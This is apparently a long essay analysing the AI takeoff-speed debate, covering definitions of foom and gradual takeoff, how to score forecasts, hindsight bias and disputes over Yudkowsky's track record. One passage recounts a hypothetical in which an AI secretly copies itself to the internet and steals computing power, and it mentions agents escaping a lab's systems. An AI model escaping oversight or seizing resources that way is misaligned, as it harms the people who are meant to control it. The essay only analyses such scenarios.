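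Shlegeris granted that even ten years is short on a cosmic scale. But when he worked at MIRI, he had understood Yudkowsky to be making a much stronger claim, that AI would go from being almost useless for intellectual work to being able to overpower humanity within days, weeks or months. Shlegeris thought many predictions from people around MIRI made sense only if they believed this. Alongside the quotations from 2008 and 2015, the thread also includes the complaint that newcomers "miss how fast people were actually talking about".

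One participant replied that getting from village idiot to Einstein could take another ten years, with two major theoretical breakthroughs and another slump in AI research along the way, and the curve would still be "damn close to" vertical. Others thought Yudkowsky had conceded too much. His chart had no labelled axes, and they had always taken it to show how much room there is above Einstein, not how long AI would take to reach his level.

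Five years is long compared with the time a competitor needs to catch up. This matters more for a foom than how short five years is in the history of technology. If one AI overtakes everyone within weeks, no rival can copy it and no government can respond. Within five years, rivals can copy a lot, as they did with reasoning models.

Yudkowsky's supporters can cite his 2008 remark about a two-year foom, but those two years began at the critical point. By contrast, people still did most of the research during the five years he described in 2025.

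### The Riemann hypothesis without the month

AI reached Alexander's milestone on 20 November 2026. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams 2026) recounts how the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge worked with Claude to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He released it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. The next day, a group of independent mathematicians announced that several checking programs had found every step valid.

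Nobody has started building the ring around the sun, and AI took much longer than a month to reach its current ability. It still failed at four-digit sums in 2023, so even counting from then, the progress took about three years, and anyone could watch it happen. Two systems reached Olympiad gold in the summer of 2025. In May 2026 an OpenAI model settled a fairly well-known conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In September OpenAI solved the Navier-Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems, and a month later it released 706 significant results at once.

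Yudkowsky responded to the proof by calling the Riemann hypothesis "the singular math result that had been named, in advance" as the canary for dangerously advanced AI. Alexander had indeed named it, as had Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* describes an AI that turns the solar system into computing hardware to find a proof. But both stories are about an AI with enormous power over the physical world. Alexander's proof was alarming because a cow-like AI had existed a month earlier and because the same AI was already building in space. A proof without those two circumstances is still extraordinary, but it is not an example of a hard takeoff.

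Yudkowsky did not say that it was one, but he did warn about what could come next. He compared the news to a private company announcing that it had a million tons of 15% enriched uranium, which is far richer than most reactor fuel but well short of the usual grade for weapons.

One can also fairly argue that the last stretch was sudden. The Erdős result came exactly six months before the Riemann proof, and Williams reports that it was the first time a language model had resolved even a somewhat famous problem. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting contests, gave a 10% chance that any further Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year. Progress looks startling over the six months from May 2026, but it looks like steady improvement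 over the six years from GPT-3.

The milestone may also have been easier than people assumed when they chose it. Mathematicians are still checking a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI. If the proof is correct, one person could do what Alexander and Bostrom had used as an example of a superintelligence's abilities.

### "Slow", "gradual" and "continuous"

The gradualists' terms have been no more stable. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) collects definitions from Good's onwards, including two from Christiano's 2018 essay. One is his opening description of "a continuous acceleration" spread across the economy or a large firm. The other is his doubling test, which defines a fast takeoff as any case that fails it.

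The two definitions can lead to opposite answers. Suppose that every benchmark rises smoothly, many companies stay level, and superintelligence arrives in late 2027. This is a slow takeoff by the description but almost certainly a fast one by the test, because there is no time left for a four-year doubling. Taken literally, the test would also classify a world as "fast" if AI stalled and output never doubled in four years, though Christiano obviously didn't have that case in mind.

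Yudkowsky complained about another ambiguity in 2021. Christiano had written that a slow takeoff seems to mean AI has a larger impact on the world, sooner. Yudkowsky called this wording disingenuous. He said gradualists expected large effects sooner relative to the arrival of superintelligence, but usually later than he did when counting from the present.

Continuous progress can be fast, but readers may easily assume otherwise because introductions to the debate tend to treat "soft takeoff", "gradualism" and "continuous progress" as names for one view, opposed to a sudden change of phase. In the 2025 thread, one participant argued that takeoff had already begun, because AI was making programmers and mathematicians more productive. Another replied that there was no sign of it in world output, and that if takeoff really had begun with the world so little changed, Christiano would have to call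 it fast. So a takeoff that lasts several years could be slower than the one Yudkowsky described in 2008 but faster than the one Christiano described in 2018.

Economists' thresholds add to the confusion. Cunningham quotes two definitions from 2021. Tom Davidson defined "explosive growth" as growth in world output of more than 30% a year, and the economist William Nordhaus defined a "Singularity" as growth above 20%. If the world economy grew by 25% a year, it would double in just over three years. That would be a singularity by Nordhaus's definition and a slow takeoff by Christiano's, but not yet explosive growth by Davidson's.

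### How to measure a jump

AI Impacts has a more exact way to test whether progress was continuous. Its researchers choose a measure, fit a trend to the past data and calculate how many years ahead of that trend a new result is. Across 38 trends in the history of technology, they found ten events that were each more than a hundred years ahead of the earlier trend.

The result depends heavily on the measure. *Thomas Kwa's Shortform* gives a long-run trend in which the length of the tasks that AI can complete doubles every six to seven months. Suppose the doubling time is six months and, to use invented task lengths, the best model can complete eight-hour tasks. Six months later, a new model completes 64-hour tasks. The trend predicted 16 hours, so the new model is two doublings, or one year, ahead of it.

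Suppose other researchers measure the share of 40-hour projects the best model can finish alone. That share had been rising by one percentage point a year, and the new model raises it from 2% to 50%. The trend predicted 2.5%, so the model is 47.5 years ahead of it. A gradualist could cite the first measurement and Yudkowsky this one, both about the same model. The example illustrates his point about IQ and its effects on society.

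Real examples show the same thing. The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic was a large jump in the speed of ocean crossings but not in the speed of aeroplanes, because the first aeroplane with enough range was already much faster than any ship. The Paris Gun, which Germany used to shell Paris in the First World War, fired shells six times higher than anything people had launched before, but it was not very effective as a weapon. AlexNet is not on the list, although people often cite it as a sudden breakthrough.

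The method is also less sensitive when the trend is steep. If task length doubles every seven months, a jump worth ten years of progress requires about 17 doublings, or a 130,000-fold increase. An AI that could do one-hour tasks would have to be followed directly by one that could do tasks that take a person about 65 working years. Hardly any conceivable model could make that jump, so progress in task length will look continuous by this standard almost whatever happens. It could look continuous even if task length eventually doubled every week, as long as the pace increased in small steps.

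AI Impacts found ten jumps in 38 trends, but that rate doesn't give the odds of a jump in AI, because AI Impacts looked for trends that seemed likely to contain one. One reader tried to estimate a proper rate and got 24%. The AI researcher Rohin Shah argued for a lower starting point, perhaps 5%, partly because Yudkowsky's side needs a jump at around human-level ability, not just somewhere along the curve.

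### New definitions in 2026

In February 2026, Ajeya Cotra proposed measuring takeoff by its effects on physical technology. Takeoff is usually defined as the time from AGI to superintelligence, but Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, calls both terms very slippery. She argues that people with the shortest timelines often mean something milder by AGI, which makes the takeoff after it seem longer.

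She starts from the average pace of progress over the last 20 years or so in fields such as batteries, materials, robotics and spacecraft. She then supposes that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of the scientists in these fields, and asks how many years of progress at the old pace the fields would make in each calendar year.

On the fast view, AI improves itself for some months while physical technology hardly changes. It then needs only months, weeks or days to create things that people would have taken centuries to develop. On the slow view, the feedback loop also has to include factories and chip production, so physical changes show up earlier and the world becomes unrecognisable over years. Cotra suspects that most people who doubt the extreme risks expect no takeoff at all, and think AI might speed research up modestly or just keep it from slowing down.

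Her yardstick makes it clearer why speed matters. If one country is six months ahead and technology is moving at ten times the old pace, its lead equals five years of progress at the old pace. At 400 times the old pace, the same lead equals two centuries, which would probably let the country impose its will on everyone else. But there is no agreed way to count years of progress across such different fields. "Slow" has also come to mean something faster again, since Cotra's slow takeoff would have struck most economists as absurdly fast.

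"Recursive self-improvement" has loosened in a similar way. In 2007 Yudkowsky used it for a "seed AI" designed to understand and modify itself. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, traces the phrase's sudden popularity to an Anthropic report about its engineers' productivity. It cites the report's figure that Claude wrote 80% of the company's code, up from less than 5% before a preview of its coding tool came out. When OpenAI published its own material on the subject, the programmer Simon Willison joked that recursive self-improvement was "their new AGI" (Willison 2026). OpenAI had long organised itself around the term AGI.

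Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, distinguished two meanings of the term in June 2026. As Cunningham quotes him, the "maximalist" version is an AI that can design its own successor without help, and the "prosaic" version is a compounding speed-up in the productivity of AI companies. METR's study of Anthropic found a speed-up but didn't establish that it compounds, so it supports only part of the prosaic version.

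In February, Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, published a two-part essay called "On Recursive Self-Improvement". He subtitled the first part "Thoughts on the automation of AI research", which is a broader idea than an AI rewriting its own code, since a company can automate research step by step. By mid-November he had written another post proposing how to name and approach the process. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses several responses, including this post.

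Mowshowitz accepts that recursive self-improvement has no exact starting moment, but he still finds it useful to speak of a point at which it has clearly begun, when people are less and less involved and each advance speeds up the next. He also asks which event people's timelines are meant to predict. It might be the arrival of an AI with a particular ability, a visible effect on the physical world, or the point after which human decisions no longer matter, and these could be years apart.

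### One history, four verdicts

Changing a definition is reasonable when the old one was vague or measured the wrong thing. It is moving the goalposts when someone relaxes the definition to fit what happened but keeps the conclusions or credit that depended on the stricter one. The table applies four definitions to the years 2020 to 2026.

| Definition | What it requires | Verdict so far |
|---|---|---|
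| Yudkowsky's foom (2008) | One AI pulls far ahead of everyone within weeks or hours | Has not happened |
| The looser "fast" of 2025 | AI goes from poor to expert work within several years | Has happened in mathematics and much of programming |
| Christiano's slow takeoff (2018) | World output doubles in four years before it first doubles in one | Undecided, as neither doubling has happened |
| Continuous progress in task length | No large jump above the existing trend | Continuous, though the trend may have steepened |

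Yudkowsky's concession about the chart was an honest correction because he openly said he had misjudged the time. Someone who cites the second row as proof of foom is moving the goalposts, unless they also give up the conclusions that depended on a takeoff of weeks, such as the claim that rivals would have no time to react.

Gradualists could do the same in the other direction. If superintelligence arrives in 2027 and they point to smooth benchmarks, they will have swapped Christiano's test for the one in the last row, which AI could hardly have failed. Christiano has so far kept to his test. Cotra's yardstick is a refinement too, but she published it before anyone could know which camp it would favour, and the sceptics could still win under it.

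## Predictions that apply only once AI can do AI research

The most common defence of the sudden view is that its supporters predicted a jump only after AI could do AI research, so years of smooth progress before then do not refute it. Yudkowsky's version of this jump, known as "foom", has not happened, but he never said it would happen before that point.

### The defence and where it came from

A clear statement of the defence comes from a LessWrong discussion in late 2024, soon after OpenAI's first reasoning models appeared. One participant said that slow takeoff had largely won the debate. Another replied that people had expected fast, discontinuous change only once AGI was "competent enough to do AI R&D" and could improve itself. They conceded that "the smoothness so far has been mildly surprising to me", but said that most of the debate had been about something else and that hardly anyone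 had made strong predictions about the earlier period.

Yudkowsky had already stated this condition in his 2008 post *Hard Takeoff*, where he expected a discontinuity "at the point where the AI understands how to do AI theory". A commenter pointed out at the time that if the intelligence explosion could not start until an AI could rewrite an AI textbook, people might get years or decades of warning.

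But Yudkowsky wrote in that post that self-improvement was "nowhere near being the only such factor". Humans share about 95% of their DNA with chimpanzees but can do vastly more, which he took as slight evidence that a mind might become far more powerful once it gained one last "gear". He also thought computers were so far ahead of AI theory that whoever got the theory right could cause a huge jolt with existing hardware.

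Both of these jumps could happen before AI can do research. Reasoning models are perhaps the nearest thing to a last gear so far, and developers have needed ever more hardware rather than finding that they already had plenty. The years of smooth progress therefore count somewhat against these two parts of the 2008 view. They don't count against the part about self-improvement, which applies only once AI can do AI research.

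### How much smooth progress can prove

The prediction that AI's abilities will leap once AI can do AI research can't be scored as right or wrong until AI can do that research. Steady progress before then is evidence neither for nor against it. Yudkowsky came close to counting only the favorable evidence from this period in 2017, when he cited AlphaGo Zero's rapid rise as support for his side although no AI had improved itself. Anyone who counts a sudden gain in Go as evidence for a sudden leap should also count a steady gain in programming as evidence against one.

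The same rule applies to gradualists such as Christiano. In 2021 Yudkowsky wrote that his own story looked like "business as usual until the world starts to end sharply", while in Christiano's, smooth growth continued until it ended the world smoothly. He thought both of them would predict the near future "by extrapolating straight lines while those are available". Christiano suspected that they did disagree about the near future, but said that if they didn't, Yudkowsky shouldn't say in five years "and see how much the world looked like I said?" Those five years have now passed, and if the two did expect the same near future, Christiano shouldn't cite them as evidence for his view either.

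How much the years of smooth progress should change a reader's belief depends on how likely that progress was under each view. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it was 90% likely under the gradual view and 70% likely under the sudden view. A reader who started at even odds should now favour the gradual view by 90 to 70, or about 56:44. If smooth progress was 90% likely under both views, the odds should stay at 50:50. If it was 90% likely under the gradual view but only 10% likely under the sudden view, the odds should move to 90:10.

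The participant's mild surprise suggests something like the first case, because someone who thought smooth progress as likely as the gradualists did would have been no more surprised than they were.

A gradualist could answer that small pieces of evidence add up. Five independent observations, each 90% likely on one view and 70% likely on the other, would move even odds to about 78:22 in favour of the first. But benchmark scores, revenue and investment are not independent, because all of them tend to rise when companies spend more on computing power. Smooth graphs of five such measures may therefore be only slightly stronger evidence than a smooth graph of one.

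### What the sudden view implied about the years before

The defence works fully only if the sudden view had no implications for the period before AI could do AI research. Christiano argued in 2023 that it had some, citing AI's growing revenue. A supporter of the sudden view replied that his belief in a fast takeoff implied nothing about early revenue. He compared it to the law of conservation of energy, which nobody doubts for failing to predict the half-life of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen.

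Christiano answered that anyone who expects a fast takeoff must also expect that weaker AI won't transform the world first. If it did, the takeoff would have been slow, and AGI's later arrival would matter much less. The fast-takeoff view therefore implies some limit on how much AI earns before the jump, even if its supporters never say what that limit is.

He suggested treating the ceiling as equally likely to fall in each tenfold step between $10 million and $10 trillion a year. He guessed that large, general AI systems would earn about $1 billion in 2023, which would take them through the first two of the six steps. His opponent objected that the first steps were not a test, because everyone had long known that AI could earn a billion dollars. The translation industry alone was supposedly worth $60 billion a year.

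The table shows how much this objection matters. It gives the odds in favour of the gradual view for someone who started at even odds, assuming that revenue was certain to reach each level if that view was correct.

| Where the ceiling could be on the sudden view | Revenue reaches $1 billion | Revenue reaches $100 billion | Revenue reaches $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million to $10 trillion | 1.5 to 1 | 3 to 1 | 6 to 1 |
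| $1 billion to $10 trillion | 1 to 1 | 2 to 1 | 4 to 1 |
| $1 trillion to $10 trillion | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |

Someone who chooses the last row loses nothing until AI earns more than a trillion dollars a year, but then stakes everything on a single step. Christiano asked what principle could make $1 trillion possible and $10 trillion impossible. His opponent said he needed to think more about where he expected the ceiling to be.

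In his 2021 exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky stated one economic implication of his view. He expected world output "to stay on trend up until the world ends abruptly". It has stayed on trend so far, but this barely favors his view over Christiano's, because Christiano also expected AI to have a large effect on total output only fairly late. Output would distinguish the two views only if it started to grow much faster before the jump. The participant who defended the sudden view in 2024 was willing to bet at two to one that Christiano's four-year doubling would not come first, but noted that a bet involving doomsday is hard to arrange.

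The idea that a fast takeoff would come without warning comes more from other people's summaries of Yudkowsky than from Yudkowsky himself. In Astral Codex Ten's summary, conventional wisdom would still put transformative AI thirty years away when a fast takeoff began. That hardly describes 2026, when prominent researchers openly discuss superintelligence within a year or a few years. Yudkowsky's own claim in 2021 was weaker and much harder to refute. He guaranteed that after any fast takeoff, people could look back and find earlier systems that had foreshadowed it, but he didn't think those systems would have transformed society.

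Critics also say the sudden-takeoff view implied that AGI would come from small or secretive projects. *COT Scaling Implies Slower Takeoff Speeds*, the post that started the 2024 discussion, describes a general feeling before GPT-3 that AGI would "rapidly foom". It claims GPT-3 made clear that the first AGI would need a large laboratory and a supercomputer costing billions. The post quotes nobody who held the earlier view, though Yudkowsky had taken very small teams seriously.

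By 2021, however, he set his example of a fast takeoff inside DeepMind. An AI helps with a dozen internal experiments, and the staff then have its successor improve itself. Excited by the result, they give the successor ten times the computing power. It hides a version of itself elsewhere on the internet, steals more computing power and reaches superintelligence. He stressed that this was only one possibility. The 2024 post called the idea that an AI would simply copy itself to the internet "nonsense". That dismissal looks harder to defend now that agents have escaped from OpenAI's systems and reached the internet.

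Yudkowsky's prediction most open to being proved wrong was that AI would go from mediocre to great at self-improvement in a month, or possibly an hour. He made it in a reply to Christiano that Astral Codex Ten quotes. He reasoned from human history, in which people took 10,000 years to go from being mediocre at improving their mental systems to barely being able to build AI, a very short time by evolutionary standards.

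Anthropic was already acknowledging a significant speed-up from AI in August 2026. If those models were mediocre self-improvers and Yudkowsky meant the month literally, he was wrong about the gap, because more than three months had passed by December without a great self-improver. His supporters can say that the AI of 2026 isn't even mediocre yet, or that he meant the month only as an illustration.

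### Words without numbers

Vague wording is a separate problem. "World output will double within six months of AI taking over all AI research" is conditional but fairly exact, so people could score it soon after the condition came true. "Takeoff will be sharp" is so vague that it would be hard to score even after the takeoff had finished.

Two people in the 2024 discussion used words for takeoff speed in incompatible ways. The post's author called a transition "slow" if it took months or years and "fast" if it took hours or days. A commenter expected recursive self-improvement to take months rather than years, which they said would count as a "sharp takeoff" for most purposes. If the transition took six months, the author could call it slow, the commenter could call it sharp, and both could say it had gone as they expected.

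Someone who predicts a "sharp" takeoff without defining "sharp" can choose the definition after the event, and that choice can change which side the evidence favours. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a six-month takeoff was 20% likely on the gradual view. If "sharp" meant a matter of days, a six-month takeoff might have been 5% likely on the sudden view, and it would favour the gradual view by four to one. If "sharp" meant anything under a year, it might have been 60% likely on the sudden view, and it would favour that view by three to one.

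"Business as usual" has the same fault, since 2026 has been a fairly ordinary year for world output but far from ordinary for mathematics.

Gradualists have been vague too. Christiano expected the most powerful AI to emerge in a world where "crazy stuff is already happening" and everyone was probably "freaking out". Yudkowsky replied that one could say the world was freaking out about Covid, yet regulators still moved slowly and nobody was rushing to build more vaccine factories. According to Astral Codex Ten, when the two talked directly, Yudkowsky wanted Christiano to define "pretty crazy" concretely enough for him to disagree with it.

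Yudkowsky had a reason for avoiding numbers. A commenter on *Hard Takeoff* objected that if he couldn't predict quantitatively, he couldn't say that a foom might take an hour or a day but not six months. He answered that predicting exactly where the asteroid Apophis will go is a different problem from estimating how small a gap it must pass through to hit Earth. He is right that someone can rule out a range of durations without predicting an exact one, but he still has to say where the range begins and ends. He once suggested that it runs from a week to a century, but he also said that a two-year foom would preserve his argument, and two years is well inside that range.

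Yudkowsky gave a better reason in 2021, when he argued that the milestones people care about are hard to name in advance. People want to know when humans will land on the moon, he wrote, and a smooth graph of brain size over the last million years doesn't help predict that. Christiano offered to use any measure Yudkowsky preferred to money and benchmarks, and said he would be sceptical if Yudkowsky couldn't propose one. A view may be true even if nobody can measure it, but its holder can't build a forecasting record on it.

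### A condition that arrives by degrees

Whether the condition has been met depends on how strictly people read it. In 2008, Yudkowsky wrote about an AI that understands AI theory the way human researchers do, and AI in 2026 still can't handle the most important parts of model training alone. If AI only has to do a substantial part of the research, the condition has been met at Anthropic, where METR attributes most of the measured speed-up to AI.

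In 2024, people already disagreed about whether AI was doing AI research. One participant in the LessWrong discussion said it was, and pointed to chip design, code and artificial training data. The defender of the sudden view agreed that "a tiny bit of that" was happening, but thought the amount of code written by AI was a poor measure of it. A commenter on *Hard Takeoff* had made a similar point in 2008. The commenter argued that people had been using artificial intelligence for over 50 years, and that anyone who hadn't yet started counting the time should say what they were waiting for.

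The first participant also found it hard to imagine a magical threshold between AI doing 99.99% of the work and all of it. Arithmetic partly supports this view. If AI did its share instantly, research would go ten times as fast when AI did 90% of the work, a hundred times as fast at 99%, and ten thousand times as fast at 99.99%. Nothing special has to happen at 100%. But if AI's share rose steadily, most of the acceleration would still come near the end, unless a shortage of computing power for experiments slowed research first.

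Because of this, it would be fairer to ask supporters of the sudden view how likely the jump is at each stage of automation, rather than look for a single day when the condition comes true. Suppose one supporter thinks the jump is equally likely at any point as AI's share of the research rises from 0% to 100%. Another puts 90% of the probability on the final tenth and spreads the rest evenly over the earlier stages. These numbers are invented, and for this example the gradual view rules out any jump.

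| AI's share of the research, with no jump yet | Odds for the gradual view against the first supporter | Odds for the gradual view against the second supporter |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 59:41 | 51:49 |
| 90% | 91:9 | 53:47 |

When AI does 90% of the work, the second supporter can fairly say that the view has hardly been tested. But that supporter must also accept that it counts heavily against the view if AI takes over the last tenth without a jump. Someone who never says at what point the jump should come can avoid being proved wrong at any stage.

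Some people have described the stages in advance. Davidson's model, as Astral Codex Ten summarises it, counts three years from the point when AI can do 20% of jobs, so people could begin to check it long before full automation. In a LessWrong discussion, *What indicators should we watch to disambiguate AGI*, one participant gave a 20% chance that by January 2027 an AI company would have AI that multiplied its research labour by ten, or 25% if people had some extra time to adopt the AI.

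That forecast has a number, a date and odds, but its outcome is still unclear a month before the deadline. Cotra guesses that Anthropic has already gained about ten times as much labour, while Kwa estimates only that researchers' output has at least doubled. If supporters of the sudden view accept a tenfold gain as their condition and Cotra is right, each further month without a jump should count against their view. If they require full automation, they can keep waiting, but they can't count the doubled pace of 2026 as the start of the explosion they predicted.

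## Hindsight and the claiming of track records

Few forecasts in this debate included both odds and a date, so people mostly claim credit by arguing that their view fits events that have already happened, such as the release of GPT-3 or the boom in data centres. This is called retrodiction, and it is usually weaker evidence than a prediction because people can adjust a view, or their reading of it, to suit a result they already know.

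Suppose a theory is so loose that its supporters would have given each of five outcomes a 20% chance. Supporters of a rival theory gave a 50% chance to the outcome that occurred, so the evidence favours the rival by 50 to 20. Afterwards, the first group can pick whichever version of their theory fits best and say it made the outcome 90% likely, so the evidence seems to favour them by 90 to 50.

Retrodiction can still be strong evidence when nobody had room to adjust the theory. Astronomers had known since the nineteenth century that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts. In 1915 Einstein derived the right figure from general relativity, which has no number he could have adjusted to get it. Theories of AI takeoff leave far more room for adjustment because they are stated largely in words.

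### Fischhoff's experiments

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured how much knowing an outcome changes people's judgement of how likely it was. For the first experiment in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of his 1975 paper, he gave students in Israel short descriptions of real events they were unlikely to know about, such as a war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal.

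One group read only the description and estimated the probability of four outcomes: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement, and a stalemate without one. Four other groups read the same description with a final sentence saying that one of these outcomes had happened. Each group was told a different outcome, so three of the four reports were false. On average, students who got no report gave a British victory a 33.8% chance, while those told that the British won gave it 57.2%. For a Gurkha victory, the averages were 21.3% with no report and 38.4% among those told that the Gurkhas won.

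Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment, using four events, which gave him 24 comparisons. In all 24, reporting an outcome raised the average probability participants gave it. The average rise was 10.8 percentage points, and the odds roughly doubled.

The students also disagreed about which facts had mattered. One fact in the description of the war was that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who believed the British had won rated its importance at 5.78 on a seven-point scale, and those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.11. A reader who knows how language models turned out can make the same mistake with the 2008 debate by treating Hanson's remark about massive data as central to his view and his praise of Cyc as an aside.

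In a second experiment, Fischhoff told students an outcome and asked them to answer as they would have without knowing it. They overestimated what they would have known. In a third, students overestimated what other people had known. 1a3orn's test asks what a believer in each view would have expected in 2008, so anyone who uses it must also set aside what they now know, which these students found hard to do.

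Some of the rise could be legitimate learning, because an outcome is some evidence of how likely it was. Fischhoff and Beyth (1974), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, avoided this problem by asking people what they had predicted and checking their answers against the original predictions. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Israeli students estimated the probabilities of fifteen possible outcomes of each trip, such as Nixon meeting Mao at least once. Some time after the visits, the researchers unexpectedly asked them to recall or reconstruct their estimates.

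When students believed an event had happened, about three-quarters of them tended to remember giving it a higher probability than they had. The share was 67% when the two questionnaires were two weeks apart and 84% when they were three to six months apart. The opposite error, remembering too low a probability for things that hadn't happened, was much weaker. On the line that Fischhoff and Beyth fitted to typical answers, a student who had given an event a 20% chance and later believed it had happened would remember saying about 61%.

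People in the takeoff debate often recall much older statements. Yudkowsky was remembering an exchange from about 13 years earlier when he described the "Car Design Cortex" argument, which 1a3orn could not find.

Attempts to repeat the 1975 results have had mixed success. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists two failures and one success. Seda and colleagues reported low replicability in 2025, while Chen and colleagues found the bias in 2021 with 890 participants. *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, another recent experiment, reported average estimates of 60.66% under hindsight instructions and 49.54% under foresight instructions, a gap close to Fischhoff's. But when the researchers asked participants for a hindsight judgement and then a foresight one, the average fell from 58.85% to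 49.22%. The bias is probably real, though people may be better at correcting for it than Fischhoff thought.

Yudkowsky knew this research well. "You have to write down your predictions in advance," he wrote in *Hindsight bias*, a blog post from 2007, the year before his debate with Hanson.

### How experts defend failed forecasts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 experts on politics and economics over about two decades and reported the results in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. Experts whose forecasts failed tended to change their minds less than they had earlier said they would. They used a few standard defences, which experts whose forecasts came true found much less appealing.

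One defence is that the forecast was almost right. In a comment on Jotto999's post, habryka conceded that GPT-4's long list of contributors counted against his view of small teams. He added that he still expected many small groups to be "quite close to the cutting edge", less than 12 months behind. This is a mild case, since he conceded the point. But a group 12 months behind cannot do what Yudkowsky imagined a small team doing, which was to get there first and leave no time for anyone else.

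Others say that they were right but early, a defence they can repeat indefinitely if they set no deadline. The participant in the 2025 discussion who allowed AI another ten years to get from village idiot to Einstein came close to making it.

A third defence is that the conditions for the forecast were never met. Some people say, for example, that foom was only supposed to start once AI could do AI research. Here the defence is partly sound, because Yudkowsky published that condition in 2008. It would be much weaker if he had added the condition after years of smooth progress.

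Tetlock's experts also excused failed forecasts by saying that something unlikely had happened. Christiano could say the same if superintelligence arrives within a year and no four-year doubling of world output comes first. He would be more justified than most people, because he had given a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

Any of these defences can be true, but they mislead because people rarely apply the same reasoning to their successes. A forecaster who claims partial credit for near misses should also take less than full credit for predictions that only narrowly came true.

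### Hanson's rule

Hanson suggested a way to limit the problem during the debate itself, in December 2008. He argued that new theories and abstractions are far too easy to invent, so people should first test them on familiar questions whose answers they can check. For unfamiliar questions, he said, they should rely on abstractions that have already made successful predictions. By this rule, Yudkowsky's account of how brains, culture and science had each sped up progress earned little credit, because he had fitted it to a history he already knew.

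Yudkowsky replied that many abstractions usually fit the known data equally well, so people need some other way to choose between them. This is a weakness in the rule, because two theories can both fit the data on ordinary industries but give different predictions for an industry in which the products do the research.

Hanson didn't fully keep to the rule either. He based his forecast of an economy that doubles every week to month on earlier jumps in growth, all of which he knew about when he built the model. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, tested his model by asking whether the pattern would survive small changes to history. They thought an industrial revolution could plausibly have started in ancient Greece, where it would probably have been slower, or come later if Europe had lacked large reserves of coal. Hanson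 would then have had different dates and speeds to extrapolate from. Moore's law, the steady rise in the number of transistors on a chip, did much better on the same test.

His more successful prediction, that AI designs would converge, followed the rule more closely.

### The 2022 dispute over Yudkowsky's record

In May 2022 Jotto999, a user of the forecasting website Metaculus, objected to Yudkowsky's claim to have done better than Hanson. Jotto999 compared Yudkowsky to a financial pundit who keeps warning of a recession, says that nobody can know when it will come, and takes credit whenever the market falls. Jotto999 argued that forecasters deserve credit only if they record their predictions beforehand and word them clearly enough that people will agree on whether the event happened. They would also have to attach probabilities and make enough predictions to rule out luck and cherry-picking.

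Yudkowsky answered in the comments with an example that helped his critics. In April 2022, Metaculus users had moved their date for an early form of AGI about five years closer. Yudkowsky had mocked them for being slow and asked whether they should instead predict what their estimate would be three years later. In May they moved the date closer by about the same amount. He now claimed this as a "successful advance prediction, if something of a meta one".

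Eli Tyre, another commenter, pointed out that if the date had not moved, Yudkowsky could have said he was only asking a question. The commenter artifex thought most Metaculus users would have predicted a five-year shift at some point within three years, because the date moved so much. The date on the site's question about general AI went from 2036 in July 2022 to 2043 in September, and later back to 2038.

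The shift in May might not have shown slow learning. One of the forecasters, David Johnston, explained that the question required a single system that could both use language and play games, and that he had doubted anyone would bother to build one. DeepMind then presented Gato, which did both, and he moved his date from 2034 to 2026.

Yudkowsky had said he didn't name years because he feared that any probabilities he stated would be "stupider than my intuitions" and that dates would harm people's mental health. Jotto999 replied that people get better at stating probabilities with practice, and that Yudkowsky could not know how good his intuitions were without testing them. The commenter lc defended Yudkowsky by saying that someone who predicts when AI will kill everyone gets no benefit from being right and looks like a crank if wrong. That is a fair reason not to give dates, but if someone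 mocks other people's dates without giving his own, readers can't check whether his are better.

A month later, Ben Garfinkel, who studies AI governance, argued in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022) that people should give Yudkowsky's estimates of AI risk no more weight than those of anyone else who is smart and has thought about the subject for a long time. He used older examples to support this. In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky had guessed that transformative nanotechnology would arrive "no later than 2010", and expected it to cause human extinction by default. In 2001 he apparently believed that his own small team could build an AI that would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010.

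Garfinkel acknowledged that his examples were cherry-picked and said that a fuller survey would make Yudkowsky look better. Yudkowsky had disowned his early work, but Garfinkel thought the nanotechnology forecast was still relevant because it closely resembled Yudkowsky's current, confident prediction that a new technology would soon kill everyone.

Richard Ngo replied that a mixed record is "the price of entry" for anyone who breaks new ground, and that people with cleaner records have mostly avoided making big claims. Garfinkel answered that someone can be unusually original without being unusually good at estimating probabilities. Rohin Shah illustrated why the probabilities matter. Someone 99.99% sure that AI will wipe out humanity should value work against other causes of extinction, such as engineered pandemics, at a ten-thousandth of what it would otherwise be worth, while someone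 who puts the chance at 50% should only halve its value.

Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, objected that the critics were applying a double standard. Jotto999 had said that Yudkowsky's informal successes did not amount to a track record, and then shared Garfinkel's list of informal failures on Twitter. Bensinger said that counting only forecasts given as probabilities was like leaving both the chemist Linus Pauling's discoveries and his bad arguments for huge doses of vitamin C out of his record. He would accept this strict meaning if people applied it evenly, but then track records would be a very small part of what people know about anyone's judgement. David Manheim later reviewed Jotto999's post and agreed with its main point, but thought it had focused too much on Yudkowsky and noted that few people in the field had a significant forecasting record.

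Jotto999 answered that when someone claims to anticipate events well, others can fairly point to statements that look wrong, even if nobody can formally score those statements.

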